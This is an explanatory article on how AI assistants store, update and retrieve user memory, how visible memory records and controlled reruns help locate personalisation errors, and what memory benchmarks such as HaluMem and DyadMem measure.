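# User-visible memory as a way to diagnose personalisation errors in AI assistants

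## How an assistant remembers a user, and what the user can see

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude can carry information about a person from one conversation into the next. Someone who mentions being vegetarian in March can ask for dinner ideas in June and get recipes without meat. Tailoring answers in this way is called personalisation, and the information used is the assistant's memory. Providers let users see some of that memory, mainly so that they can correct or delete it. The stored text could also help a user or developer find the cause of a personalisation error, which is an answer that is worse than it should be because information about the user was wrong, outdated, missing, irrelevant or misapplied.

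### Where the memory sits

The large language model that writes an assistant's answers does not learn from ordinary chats. Its weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed while people use it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) separates three things that are often called memory: what training left in the weights; the context, which is the text available to the model at a given moment; and the logs, profiles and documents that a product keeps outside the model and selectively inserts into the context. An assistant's memory of its user is kept in this outside storage.

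OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". A chatbot can answer a follow-up question in the same conversation because the surrounding system makes the earlier messages available along with the new one. Memory extends this method across conversations. The system stores text about the user and later places some of it in the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it writes.

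Some research systems hold memories in the model's weights or internal numerical states. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) notes that memory in internal states is hard to inspect, edit or trace to anything the user said. Companies may also train later models on chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may use both chats and remembered information from personal accounts for training while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. This training is a different process from the one that lets an assistant recall a particular user's diet when they ask about dinner.

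### Five steps from conversation to answer

Everything a system keeps about a user outside the weights makes up the memory store: past chats, summaries, and memory entries, which are single stored statements such as "is vegetarian". Researchers divide the work around the store in different ways. Garg, Song and Kolhe (2026), in *MemFail*, count three operations (summarisation, storage and retrieval). Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, a benchmark for errors in memory systems, count four, which they write as a chain. With *D* for the past dialogue and *q* for the new question:

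- *M* = U(E(*D*)): extraction E turns the dialogue into entries, and updating U works them into the store *M*;
- *R* = Retrieve(*M*, *q*): retrieval picks the entries that bear on the question;
- *answer* = A(*R*, *q*): the system builds a prompt and the model responds.

The final operation includes both building the prompt and writing the answer. Treating these as separate steps, for a total of five, is useful because a badly built prompt and a badly written answer need different repairs. OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization* (2026), a tutorial with working code for a travel-booking assistant, shows all five steps, and one of its examples is a vegetarian.

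**Extraction** turns conversation into memory entries. In the tutorial, the user asks the assistant to remember that they are vegetarian. The model calls a tool, which saves the note "Vegetarian (prefers vegetarian meal options when traveling)" with a date and the keyword "dietary". The note is narrower than what the user said, since the user did not mention travelling. The memory system Mem0 stores short standalone facts such as "User is vegetarian and dairy-free", according to the survey *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026), while some systems fill in a fixed form and others skip extraction and keep the raw text.

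**Updating** combines the existing store with new entries to produce a revised store. The tutorial does this at the end of a session with a separate model call. The model receives the old and new notes, with instructions to drop anything that concerns only the current trip, merge duplicates, and keep the more recent of two conflicting notes. OpenAI calls updating the "most sensitive and error-prone stage of the lifecycle". The model can delete too much, turn a guess into a long-term fact, or let contradictory notes accumulate. Products differ in when they update. Claude adds topics to memory during the chat, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains. ChatGPT has moved from saved notes to automatic synthesis, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how it revises its memory in a background process.

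**Retrieval** selects stored memories for the current request. Many systems search for entries close in meaning to the request. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) points out that a memory can match the topic and still be stale, or record a true preference without its later reversal. The travel assistant's code instead sorts the long-term notes by date and takes the six newest, so a note about diet drops out once six newer notes have arrived, even if it matters to the current request. Retrieval also includes deciding whether to search. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when context seems likely to help.

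**Prompt assembly** combines the selected items, the developer's instructions and the user's message into the finished prompt. The travel assistant's code joins general instructions, a user profile, the list of notes and a policy on how to treat them. Under that policy, the user's latest message overrides everything else, notes about the current trip override long-term ones, and the model should use memory only where it is relevant to choices of flight, hotel or insurance. Assembly can also leave out stored information. The tutorial's store records an earlier trip with a request for a vegetarian meal, but the code that builds the prompt never includes the trip history.

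**Generation** produces the answer from the prompt. In the conventional design that *LightMem* (2025) describes, the system combines the retrieved entries with the query before calling the model, so the model works from those entries rather than the whole store. The model also draws each answer from a range of probable ones, so the same prompt can produce a vegetarian menu one time and something else the next.

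### Four kinds of visible record

Before chatbots existed, researchers had studied user models that let people inspect what a system had recorded about them. In today's assistants, "visible memory" can mean any of four different records.

In the simplest case, the user can see the stored entries. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's users can read the stored text of each entry under Topics in the settings, and can change or delete it. ChatGPT's older list of saved memories is the same kind of record.

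A memory summary is an overview written for the user. ChatGPT's newer memory system has one, and users can type corrections into it. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from material that the product does not display item by item.

ChatGPT may show a list of sources below a personalised response. The list covers only that response and can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and emails, but OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor. Claude's citations are narrower and link to earlier chats when an answer refers to them.

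An execution trace is the developer's record of each step's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a dashboard where the developer of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) can see the input, output and duration of each model response and tool call, and whether it failed. Each trace covers a single turn, meaning one cycle of work on a user's message, so if an update three weeks ago introduced an error into a memory entry, the trace of today's turn will not contain that update. To follow information from the first message to the answer, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, had to add recording code to each memory system they studied, and the resulting traces could reach tens of megabytes.

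Users can see entries, summaries and sources lists in the product. Normally, only the people who build or operate the system can see traces, and a developer who has a trace can usually read the memory store as well.

### Kinds of personalisation error

Some of the examples below come from OpenAI's account of its own memory system. Others come from *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), a study in which people checked what models inferred from real conversations. Examples without a source are invented.

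| Kind of error | What is amiss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The information was never true | After one translation request, the system records that the user "is learning French" (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Outdated | The information used to be true | The user has flown home, and the assistant still suggests late-night food in Singapore (OpenAI) |
| Missing | Useful information never shapes the answer | A photographer who has already described their camera gets a generic shopping list (OpenAI) |
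| Irrelevant | A true fact turns up where the question has nothing to do with it | A question about a tax deadline brings a remark about the user's love of hiking |
| Over-applied | A true fact on the right topic governs a case it does not cover | A vegetarian asks what to grill for guests who eat meat, and gets only tofu |

Irrelevant and over-applied facts are both cases of over-personalisation, the use of a true fact about the user where it should not have affected the answer. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, wrote test questions for each situation. Some are wholly outside the user's recorded interests, while others, which they call baiting, look related to a stored fact but are not about it. Their definition of over-personalisation also includes answers that keep returning to the same memories and answers that sacrifice accuracy to flatter the user's beliefs. Over-personalisation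 is hard to diagnose because every stored entry may be correct and the model may still misjudge where it applies. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) also treats the problem as one of scope, in which the model has to work out whether to use each recalled preference and how far it applies to the present request.

These labels describe what is wrong with the information or its use, but not which step failed. For example, *PersonaMem-v3* puts "missing or unretrieved memory" under one heading. The two look identical to the user, but in the first case the system has no record of the fact, and in the second it has a correct record that it did not retrieve.

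### One steak recipe, five possible causes

Suppose the user who mentioned in March that they were vegetarian asks in June for something nice to cook on Friday, and the assistant replies with a steak recipe.

Extraction may have failed in March. The system may have saved nothing, or interpreted the remark as being about a friend who was coming to dinner. Or it may have saved a note like the travel assistant's, which ties the preference to travelling and so seems not to apply at home.

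The error may have arisen later, when the system updated its memory. In April the user asked how to cook a rib-eye for their father's birthday, and the system merged that request with the older entry into "eats meat on occasion". Deng and colleagues describe this pattern, in which a bad update overwrites an initially correct preference and the failure appears far from its origin.

The entry may also be intact but not retrieved. A request for "something nice to cook on Friday" doesn't mention diet, so a similarity search could easily rank notes about the user's oven or Friday habits above the entry. A rule that takes the six newest notes could also miss it.

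Prompt assembly can go wrong even when the right entry is available. The code might cut the memory list short to save space, or pair the entry with an unsuitable instruction. For example, a developer who copied the travel assistant's policy into a cooking assistant would be telling the model to use memory only for flights, hotels and insurance.

Finally, the prompt may have contained the entry, clearly worded and properly introduced, and the model wrote a steak recipe anyway.

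The right remedy depends on the cause of the error. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) matches each faulty stage with its own repair: rewrite the entry from the original message, merge again from earlier versions, search with a new query, or answer again from the evidence already there. Typing "I am vegetarian" into the memory page is a sensible response if the entry was lost or garbled. But if the entry was there and the system failed to fetch it, the system may fail to fetch a second copy too.

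Chen and colleagues point out that a score for the final answer can show that it was wrong, but not at which stage the error began. The user in June has a steak recipe and, depending on the product, a list of memory entries, a summary or a few named sources. The developer may also have a trace. Which of these records would let someone tell the five causes apart?

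## How each visible record narrows down the cause of an error

The user with the steak recipe had given the assistant only one fact to remember. A changed preference is harder to trace because the memory store may contain both the old version and the new one. Suppose a user says in March that she is vegetarian and in August that she now eats fish. In October she asks what to order at a seafood restaurant, and the assistant recommends the vegetable pasta. The answer is wrong because it doesn't reflect what she said in August. Finding the cause means finding the step at which the system lost that fact.

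### The pipeline as a chain of functions

The functions introduced earlier cover all five steps once prompt assembly has one of its own, B. With *D* for the past conversations and *q* for the October question:

- *M* = U(E(*D*)): extraction E and updating U produce the store *M*;
- *C* = R(*M*, *q*): retrieval R selects a set *C* of stored items for the question;
- *P* = B(*C*, *q*): prompt assembly B combines those items with the question and the developer's instructions to make the prompt *P*;
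- *a* = A(*P*): the model A writes the answer *a*.

The first line shows a repeated process as a single step, but the October store results from updates in March and August and any in between. The last line does not account for chance.

B is usually missing from published schemes. HaluMem, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues that supplied most of this notation, counts it as part of answering. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the arrangement of the context under retrieval and the wording of the answer prompt under answering. If retrieval finds the August entry but the code then cuts it from the list to fit a length limit, a scheme without B would attribute the error either to the search, which worked, or to the model, which never received the fact.

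Any division into steps is partly a convention. In one system that Deng and colleagues studied, a search can miss an entry and a model can then wrongly judge the results sufficient. The resulting error could be attributed to either one, so they treat the search and the judgement as a single operation.

### When a step counts as faulty

The rule for finding a fault comes from Jiang and colleagues: a step is faulty when its input states a needed fact and its output does not. If *f* is the needed fact, and *z* ⊨ *f* means that *z* states *f* correctly, then a step *s* is faulty when

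input(*s*) ⊨ *f* and output(*s*) ⊭ *f*.

In the example, *f* is "she eats fish", and the August conversation contains it. If extraction produces no entry about fish, extraction is faulty. If extraction produces "has started eating fish" but the revised store still has only "is vegetarian", updating is faulty. The same comparison works for retrieval and prompt assembly. Generation needs a different test, because a good restaurant recommendation doesn't have to mention the user's diet. The model is at fault if the prompt contains every needed fact and the answer is still wrong.

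Under this rule, a step is not faulty merely because it passes on an error from an earlier step. If the August fact was never stored, the failure to find it is not a retrieval error.

Jiang and colleagues make two exceptions, both for cases where the fact survives the step that causes the error. Updating can keep a fact but put it in a longer entry that the search no longer finds. They count this as an updating fault because splitting the entry again restores the answer. Retrieval can also fetch the right entry along with others that make the answer wrong, which they count as a retrieval fault. A developer who only checks whether the fact is still there will look for these faults in the wrong step.

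A long history may contain many faults, most of them irrelevant to the answer in question. Deng and colleagues therefore look for the earliest decisive fault, which is the first faulty step whose correction alone would have made the answer right, provided that every later step depending on it worked properly. Suppose that in May the system recorded the wrong date for the user's sister's birthday, and in August it lost the fish entry. Correcting the birthday would not fix the restaurant recommendation, so the earliest decisive fault is the August update.

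The definition assumes that later steps work correctly. Suppose the model also tends to overlook dietary entries. Restoring the August entry might then leave the pasta recommendation unchanged, but the update would still be the earliest decisive fault, because the restored entry would have been enough for a working model to get the recommendation right. The definition identifies where the error began, and the system may need other repairs as well. Deng and colleagues use the ideal replay only as a definition. Rerunning everything after an early correction would take a lot of computation for a long history, and a later step could still fail.

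### What each record adds

A developer who can open the records one at a time can check each for the August fact.

| Records available | What follows about the pasta recommendation |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | Any of the five steps may be at fault |
| Plus the current store | No mention of fish: extraction or updating lost the fact. Fish mentioned: the fault is in retrieval, prompt assembly or generation |
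| Plus the store's version history | If the current store lacks the fact but an earlier version or a newly extracted entry had it: updating. If none ever did: extraction |
| Plus the retrieved set | If the store has the fact but the retrieved set does not: retrieval. If both have it: prompt assembly or generation |
| Plus the final prompt | If the retrieved set has the fact but the prompt does not: prompt assembly. If both have it: generation |

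These conclusions hold when the answer depends on one fact and there is one fault. They also require the records as they were when the assistant answered. If a background process has changed the store since October, today's memory page may contain a fact that was missing then, or lack one that was present.

The version history has to include what extraction produced, even entries that updating rejected, as well as old versions of saved entries. Otherwise, if the system extracted "has started eating fish" and then discarded it as a duplicate before saving anything, no saved entry would ever have mentioned fish, and a reader would wrongly blame extraction. Garg and colleagues ran into this problem in their benchmark. When a system distorts a fact and then writes nothing, the final store alone doesn't show which operation caused the omission, so they count it as a storage error by convention.

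Diagnosing an error also requires provenance, the link from each entry to the message it came from. An entry such as "enjoys Nordic food" might be all that was saved from the August remark, or it might come from a chat about a holiday in Norway. Fang and colleagues needed this link to separate extraction failures from retrieval failures, and found that recording it caused no measurable loss of accuracy.

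Without checking the memory store, an investigator can't tell whether the search missed a stored fact or the store didn't contain the fact in enough detail. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested every combination of three ways of storing conversations and three ways of searching them on 1,540 questions. Retrieval failures affected between 11% and 46% of questions, far more than failures to use what the search had found, but the paper's "retrieval failure" category covers both cases. With the best search method, the rate was 11.4% when the system kept the raw conversation, 15.1% when it kept extracted facts and 18.2% when it kept summaries. Some of that gap probably reflects detail lost before the search began.

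A user who can read every stored entry gets as far as the second row of the table, which is enough to tell whether an error arose in the two steps that write memory or the three that use it. If a user can see only a memory summary, a mention of fish shows that the system kept the fact in some form, but the fact may be in the store even if the summary omits it. Similarly, an entry missing from an incomplete sources list may still have been in the prompt.

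### Tests that need no trace

Without the later records, a user or developer can still change something and ask again. In many products, they can correct the memory entry, state the fact in the message, or switch memory off. Each new attempt should start in a fresh chat, because the old one already contains the wrong answer and any complaint about it.

To run the correction test, the user changes "is vegetarian" to "vegetarian, but eats fish since August" and asks about the restaurant again. If the assistant now recommends fish, the entry's old content probably contributed to the error, which points to a fault in extraction or updating. If it still recommends pasta, the corrected entry may not have reached the prompt, the model may have ignored it, or another copy of the old fact may remain elsewhere in the store.

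A successful correction can mislead about the cause of an error, because saving an edit may change more than the note's content. OpenAI's travel assistant, for example, retrieves the six newest notes. In a system like this, if saving an edit gives a note a new date, an old note that retrieval had been skipping will now enter the prompt. The improved answer would then suggest that the note's content was wrong, even though the main problem was retrieval.

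In the restatement test, the user leaves the memory store unchanged and writes "I eat fish" in the message, so the fact is certain to be in the prompt. If the assistant still recommends pasta, the fault lies in generation or in an instruction that overrides the user's message. A fish recommendation is less informative, because it shows only that the model can use the fact when the user has just stated it. The original fault could still be at any of the five steps. The original prompt might even have included the fact in a less prominent place.

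Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) ran a more detailed version of this test in *Know It, Act on It*. For each of 1,000 preferences belonging to simulated users, they asked the assistant directly about the preference ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?") and separately gave it a task in which the preference mattered, such as planning a spring picnic. With the memory system Mem0, the assistant knew the preference but did not act on it in 722 cases. Adding the original conversation to the prompt fixed 30.7% of these cases, which they called retrieval failures. In another 53.0%, the assistant succeeded only when they stated the preference plainly. They called these comprehension failures, since the model had the conversation but could not work out the preference from it. In the remaining 16.2%, even the plain statement did not help.

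When the simulated user had stated the preference outright, as the woman in the example did, the share of retrieval failures rose to 48.7%. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than current models, so the proportions may not hold for today's assistants. The errors were also labelled according to which repair fixed them. If Mem0 retrieved a short entry about the preference but the model overlooked it until it received the whole conversation, the error would still be labelled a retrieval failure. Checking the retrieved entries would show whether this happened.

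A user can easily check whether the assistant has a fact by asking about it directly. If the assistant answers "Do I eat fish?" correctly, the system has the fact in some form and can retrieve it for that question. But an entry about fish is easy to find with a question about fish. The restaurant question might have retrieved entries about Friday plans or favourite cuisines instead.

The memory-off test checks whether memory contributed to the error. If the assistant recommends pasta with memory on and grilled sea bass with memory off, something in memory probably led it to recommend pasta, most likely the stale March entry. If it recommends pasta both ways, the March entry may have had no effect. The August fact could still have failed to reach the prompt, since the assistant doesn't have that fact with memory off either.

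Yuan and colleagues made the same comparison for every question in their study and sorted the results by whether memory improved the answer, made it worse, left it unchanged, or changed it without affecting whether it was correct. They labelled unchanged answers "ignored", but when the system kept raw conversations, the share of these answers was 6.6% with the best search method and 24.8% with a keyword search that found fewer relevant passages. In many of the additional cases, the search had probably given the model little worth using. The two prompts also differed in their instructions, since only the one without memory told the model to answer from general knowledge. Switching memory off in a product may likewise change the instructions as well as remove the entries.

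### Why a single rerun proves little

All these tests compare answers, which vary even when nobody has changed anything. Fang and colleagues measured this variation in memory systems that AI agents repeatedly revise. When they re-evaluated the unchanged starting version of one such system, MemPro, it correctly answered a third of the questions it had previously failed. When an unchanged system failed a question and then got it right on a second attempt, it failed again on a third attempt about half the time.

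When a model graded the same MemPro answers again, 0.4% of the verdicts changed. Generating new answers from the same memory changed 7.5%, and rebuilding the memory before generating them changed 7.8%, so most of the variation came from generation. Extraction can add much more variation in other designs. In EvolveMem, rebuilding the memory with the same code changed 17% of outcomes.

This variation is especially likely to mislead someone investigating a wrong answer, because the investigation starts with a failure. If the assistant gets the restaurant question right three times in ten, a rerun after a useless correction will still look like a success three times in ten.

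A control edit, which changes an entry's wording but not its facts, helps separate the effect of the new fact from the effects of chance and rewording. Jiang and colleagues reversed the order of an entry's sentences, keeping together any that depended on each other, or put "Noted:" in front of an entry with only one sentence. They then checked that the system could still answer the question from the edited entry. A control edit should also have the same side effects as a real correction, such as a new date.

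Suppose a developer asks the October question 20 times with each of three versions of the entry, restoring the memory store each time so that the test chats do not become memories.

| Version of the entry | Right answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "Is vegetarian" | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Control edit: "Noted: is vegetarian" | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Correction: "Vegetarian, but eats fish since August" | 15 of 20 | 75% |

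The corrected entry did 45 percentage points better than the original. But the control edit did 10 points better without adding any fact, so the fairer estimate of what the new fact contributed is 75 − 40 = 35 points. The standard error of a difference between two proportions, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one batch of reruns to another, is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂) = √(0.75 × 0.25/20 + 0.40 × 0.60/20) ≈ 0.146.

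Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 29 points and a 95% interval from 6 to 64 points. The correction seems to help, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The same calculation gives an interval from −19 to 39 points for the control edit compared with the original, so its 10-point advantage could easily be due to chance.

Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the formula relies on an approximation that works well only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it usually understates the uncertainty in small ones. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If all 20 answers are right, the formula gives a single proportion a margin of error of zero. For single proportions, the paper recommends the Wilson interval, which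 avoids these problems, or a Bayesian calculation. Combining the Wilson intervals for the control edit and the correction gives a range of about 4 to 58 points for the difference. Fisher's exact test, a cautious method for small tables of counts, gives a *p*-value of 0.054, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

With 100 reruns of each version and the same success rates, the simple formula would give an interval from 22 to 48 points. A developer can automate that many reruns, but a user would have to open hundreds of chats by hand to get a firm answer about one restaurant recommendation.

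A clear effect would show that the entry's content mattered, which points to extraction or updating, but telling which of the two caused the error would still require the version history.

### Where the reasoning breaks down

Several faults can occur at once. Suppose the user is dining with her husband, who is allergic to shellfish, and the assistant is ordering for both of them. If the system has lost the records of his allergy and her change of diet, restoring only one will still lead to a bad order. Someone who tests one correction at a time will see no improvement from either and may conclude that memory is not the problem. Deng and colleagues suggest extending their definition to the smallest set of faults that must be corrected together. Finding that set is harder than finding one fault, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of suspect steps. The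 five wrong answers that remained after the correction in the table above could also come from a second fault, perhaps a search that sometimes misses the entry.

Duplicate entries can make the cause of an error harder to identify. If the store contains both "is vegetarian" and "cooks meat-free and fish-free meals", correcting one leaves the other in place, so the correction test may fail even though the corrected entry was at fault. An accurate duplicate can also hide a bad entry by supplying the right fact, until the assistant retrieves only the bad one. Jiang and colleagues found that the errors they planted rarely changed an answer when other records still contained the correct fact.

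The fault rule can blame the wrong step when memory entries contradict each other. Suppose retrieval returns both "is vegetarian" and "has started eating fish", and the prompt includes both without dates. Because the August fact reached the prompt, the rule places the fault in generation. But the model had no good way to choose between the entries, so the sensible repair is to reconcile them during updating. *MemGuard* (2026) allows for this case by separating direct contradictions among retrieved items from cases where the right item ranked too low.

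The rule also requires somebody to know which fact was needed. A developer who opens the store and finds "is vegetarian", "lives in Leeds" and "has two cats" has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Checking the store against itself doesn't help if every entry and every earlier version contains the same mistake, which is why Jiang and colleagues think such errors need a signal from outside the memory. The user can provide that signal, but only if she notices that something is missing from the page. She may also be wrong about what she told the assistant. If she mentioned the fish only to a friend, the conversations never contained the fact and no step was faulty.

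Finally, the rule looks for missing facts, so it does not help with over-personalisation, where the assistant uses a fact it should have left out. Suppose the store is fully up to date and the user asks what to cook for her brother, who loves lamb. The assistant suggests salmon. Extraction, updating, retrieval and prompt assembly all preserved a true statement about her diet, so the entry needs no correction. The memory-off test can show that memory influenced the suggestion, and a full trace can show how the entry reached the prompt. Neither shows whether retrieval should have left the entry out, whether the prompt should have limited it to meals she eats herself, or whether the model should have worked that out from the question.

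## Benchmarks that score extraction, updating and retrieval separately

To trace an error through the five steps, someone must know which fact the assistant needed. Benchmark researchers know this because they invent the user. They write a life story, generate conversations that reveal it, and mark what a memory system should have stored after each conversation. They can then check the system step by step.

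### What a final score hides

Earlier benchmarks checked only the answers. LoCoMo (2024) has ten long conversations with about 200 questions on each, and LongMemEval (2024) scatters the evidence for 500 questions through long chat histories. A wrong answer on either could come from a fault in extraction, updating or retrieval. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemOps* that a right answer can also hide a fault. Suppose a user asks an assistant to forget a temporary door code but keep the address. If the test question is about the address, a right answer doesn't show whether the code is still stored.

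Final scores on the older benchmarks also do little to distinguish good systems. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) reports 479 and 475 right answers on LongMemEval's 500 questions.

### HaluMem's separate scores

HaluMem, which Chen and colleagues released in November 2025 and revised in January 2026, grades extraction, updating and answering separately. Its 20 simulated users change jobs, fall ill and lose interest in hobbies over 10 to 20 years. The dataset contains 14,948 labelled memory points, each a fact about a user, and 3,467 questions. Eight people checked about half of the chats and rated 95.7% of the items correct.

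For extraction, the main measure is recall:

recall = marked facts that the system extracted correctly / marked facts that it should have extracted.

A second measure, accuracy, is the share of extracted entries that are true. A third, resistance to false memories, tests whether the system avoids storing wrong details that the assistant mentions and the user does not correct, such as the wrong friend's name.

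For updating, the researchers search the store for the ten entries most relevant to each marked change. GPT-4o then judges whether the system made the change correctly, got it wrong or omitted it. For answering, GPT-4o writes every answer from the entries each system retrieves, so differences between systems come from their memories rather than the answering model.

Chen and colleagues tested six systems that developers can add to an assistant. Mem0-Graph is a version of Mem0 that also records links between entries.

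| System | Recall | Accuracy of entries | Correct updates | Omitted updates | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Zep | no data | no data | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |

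Among the systems with an extraction score, only MemOS had a recall above 60%. Every other system omitted more than half of the updates, and all six answered fewer than 70% of the questions correctly. Several of HaluMem's authors also worked on MemOS, so an independent rerun would be useful.

The low recall is less damaging than it looks because the systems tended to keep the important facts. When Chen and colleagues weighted each fact by importance, Mem0's recall rose from 43% to 65%.

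HaluMem's updating scores also depend on extraction and retrieval. A system that never stored "is vegetarian" has nothing to revise when the user starts eating fish, and Chen and colleagues attribute most of the omitted updates to missing entries of this kind. If the revised entry is in the store but ranks eleventh in the search, the judge doesn't receive it and the update counts as omitted. HaluMem has no separate score for retrieval.

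A longer version of the test keeps the same facts and questions but adds general-knowledge and maths conversations until each user has about a million tokens of chat (a token is a word or part of one). Mem0's recall fell from 43% to 3% on this version. It still answered 28% of the questions correctly, probably in part because 828 of the test's questions ask about things the user never mentioned. The correct response to those is to say that the information is missing, which is easy when the memory store is nearly empty.

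MemOS's recall, by contrast, rose to 82%, but the system extracted 99,462 entries, about 5,000 per user, and only 44% were accurate. It also stored 71% of the false details planted in the assistant's replies. A user who opened a memory page that long would probably find the fact they were looking for, but could hardly check the rest.

Zep has no extraction scores because HaluMem needs a function that returns all the entries a system took from a given chat, and Zep's closest function returned only recent memories. Zep omitted 52% of the updates, but Chen and colleagues could not tell how many of those facts it had failed to extract in the first place. Memobase also lacked the function, but they could diagnose its extraction because they could run their own copy and read the stored text directly from its database.

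### Giving each step correct input

HaluMem passes each step whatever the previous one produced. Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DyadMem*, supplied correct input instead:

- for updating, the correct existing store and the correct new entries;
- for retrieval, a complete and correct store;
- for answering, exactly the entries that the question requires.

Extraction starts from the chat itself, so it needs no input from an earlier step. With this design, a low score at one step can't be caused by errors in an earlier one. The benchmark has 61,210 questions, and its entries cover both facts about the user and notes on how the assistant should work with them. It tested twenty language models, each of which did all the memory work itself.

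Given the right entries, the models answered between 79% and 96% of the questions correctly. When they had to build and search their own stores, models with downloadable weights averaged 48% and proprietary models 57%.

Models had problems at every memory step. Average extraction recall was 15% for the downloadable models and 18% for the proprietary ones. In updating, about four in five of the models' proposed deletions were marked wrong, although some may have been defensible, since a deletion counted as correct only if it removed the exact entry the annotators had chosen. In retrieval, the leading models put a relevant entry first for 85% to 89% of questions, but finding all the entries a question needed was much harder. When a question required *n* entries, even the best model's first *n* choices contained only 62% of them on average.

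The recall figures depend on how much the annotators thought worth keeping. A typical correct store held about 324 entries, while a typical model's held about 75. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 answered 75% of the questions correctly after capturing only 19% of the marked entries, so many of the entries it missed evidently made no difference to the answers. A missing entry on a memory page is therefore weak evidence about the cause of an error unless answering the question required it.

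Two other models show that a final score can badly misrepresent memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best extraction recall of all 20, at 24%, but correctly answered only 42% of the questions in the full test because it declined to answer another 42%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, captured only 8% of the entries but scored 62%, so a developer comparing final scores would choose it even though it stored much less. A quarter of its correct answers had no support in the memories it had retrieved.

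Tao and colleagues warn that the gap between their two answering scores doesn't reveal how much each step contributed to the loss. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) gets closer by comparing three conditions. The model answers normally, then from the exact stored items that contain the answer, then from the original evidence. If *a* is the share of correct answers in each condition, the total loss can be split like this:

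1 − *a*(normal) = [*a*(stored) − *a*(normal)] + [*a*(original) − *a*(stored)] + [1 − *a*(original)].

The three terms on the right are the losses from retrieval, building the store and reading. If accuracy were 60% normally, 75% with the right stored items and 90% with the original evidence, retrieval and storage would each account for 15 points and reading for 10. The paper describes these as the likely locations of errors, not complete causal proof. For example, supplying the right items also removes the irrelevant ones, so some of the "retrieval" loss may occur because irrelevant items distract the model.

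### Separating a failed search from a missing fact

In a March 2026 study, Yuan and colleagues tested nine combinations of storage and search. Because the study varied writing and retrieval independently, it can help developers decide where to spend their effort. The three search methods were keyword search, search by closeness of meaning, and a hybrid in which a language model reranks the results of both. The researchers compared answers with and without memory, sorted the wrong ones by cause, and had a model judge whether each of the five retrieved entries was relevant to the question.

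According to the paper, accuracy varied by 14 to 23 percentage points with the retrieval method and by only 3 to 8 with the writing method. Its own table of results gives different ranges:

| Way of writing | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw passages | 59.2% | 77.9% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 49.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Summaries | 62.7% | 70.1% | 73.3% |

Changing the retrieval method (along the rows) moves accuracy by 11 to 28 points, while changing the writing method (down the columns) moves it by 8 to 13. Retrieval matters more on average, but mostly because keyword search is weak. The two better retrieval methods differ by only 3 to 5 points, less than the 8 points between the best and worst writing methods. A developer who already searches by meaning might gain more by keeping the raw conversation than by improving the search.

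The breakdown of failures doesn't rule out extraction errors either, because its "retrieval failures" include cases where the fact was missing from the store, and Yuan and colleagues say they did not separately measure how much information was lost when writing to the store.

*EvalMem* (2026) adds a check for whether the needed fact was stored. When the system gives a wrong answer, a model first looks for the fact in the store, and the system's failed search counts as a retrieval error only if the fact was there. A separate test gives the answering model clean evidence to see whether it can answer the question. One wrong answer can receive several labels, whereas Deng and colleagues' MemTraceBench assigns each failure to a particular operation.

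Across seven memory systems on LoCoMo, retrieval faults affected 22.1% of questions, storage faults 7.7% and generation faults 6.5%. Retrieval is still the largest category when facts missing from storage aren't counted in it, but it covers several kinds of failure. In 12.0% of questions, the system had the fact but didn't retrieve it. In most of the other retrieval faults, the search returned the fact too far down the list or among too much irrelevant text. These failures could also be attributed to the model for not picking the fact out. The tests mostly used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, which would make such failures more common.

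*EvalMem* also tested how reliably an evaluator can tell that a fact is absent. An ordinary search using only the question as its query missed 29.8% of the evidence known to be in the store. When the evaluator repeated the search from several angles and also used the original wording of the evidence, it missed 4.4%. Similarly, someone who searches a memory page for "fish" will not find an entry that reads "pescatarian", and may wrongly conclude that extraction failed.

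Human auditors also miss evidence. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* first listed one LongMemEval answer as impossible to reach because a $500 workshop fee seemed to be missing from the evidence. A mechanical search later found the fee in the user's messages.

### Scoring one change at a time

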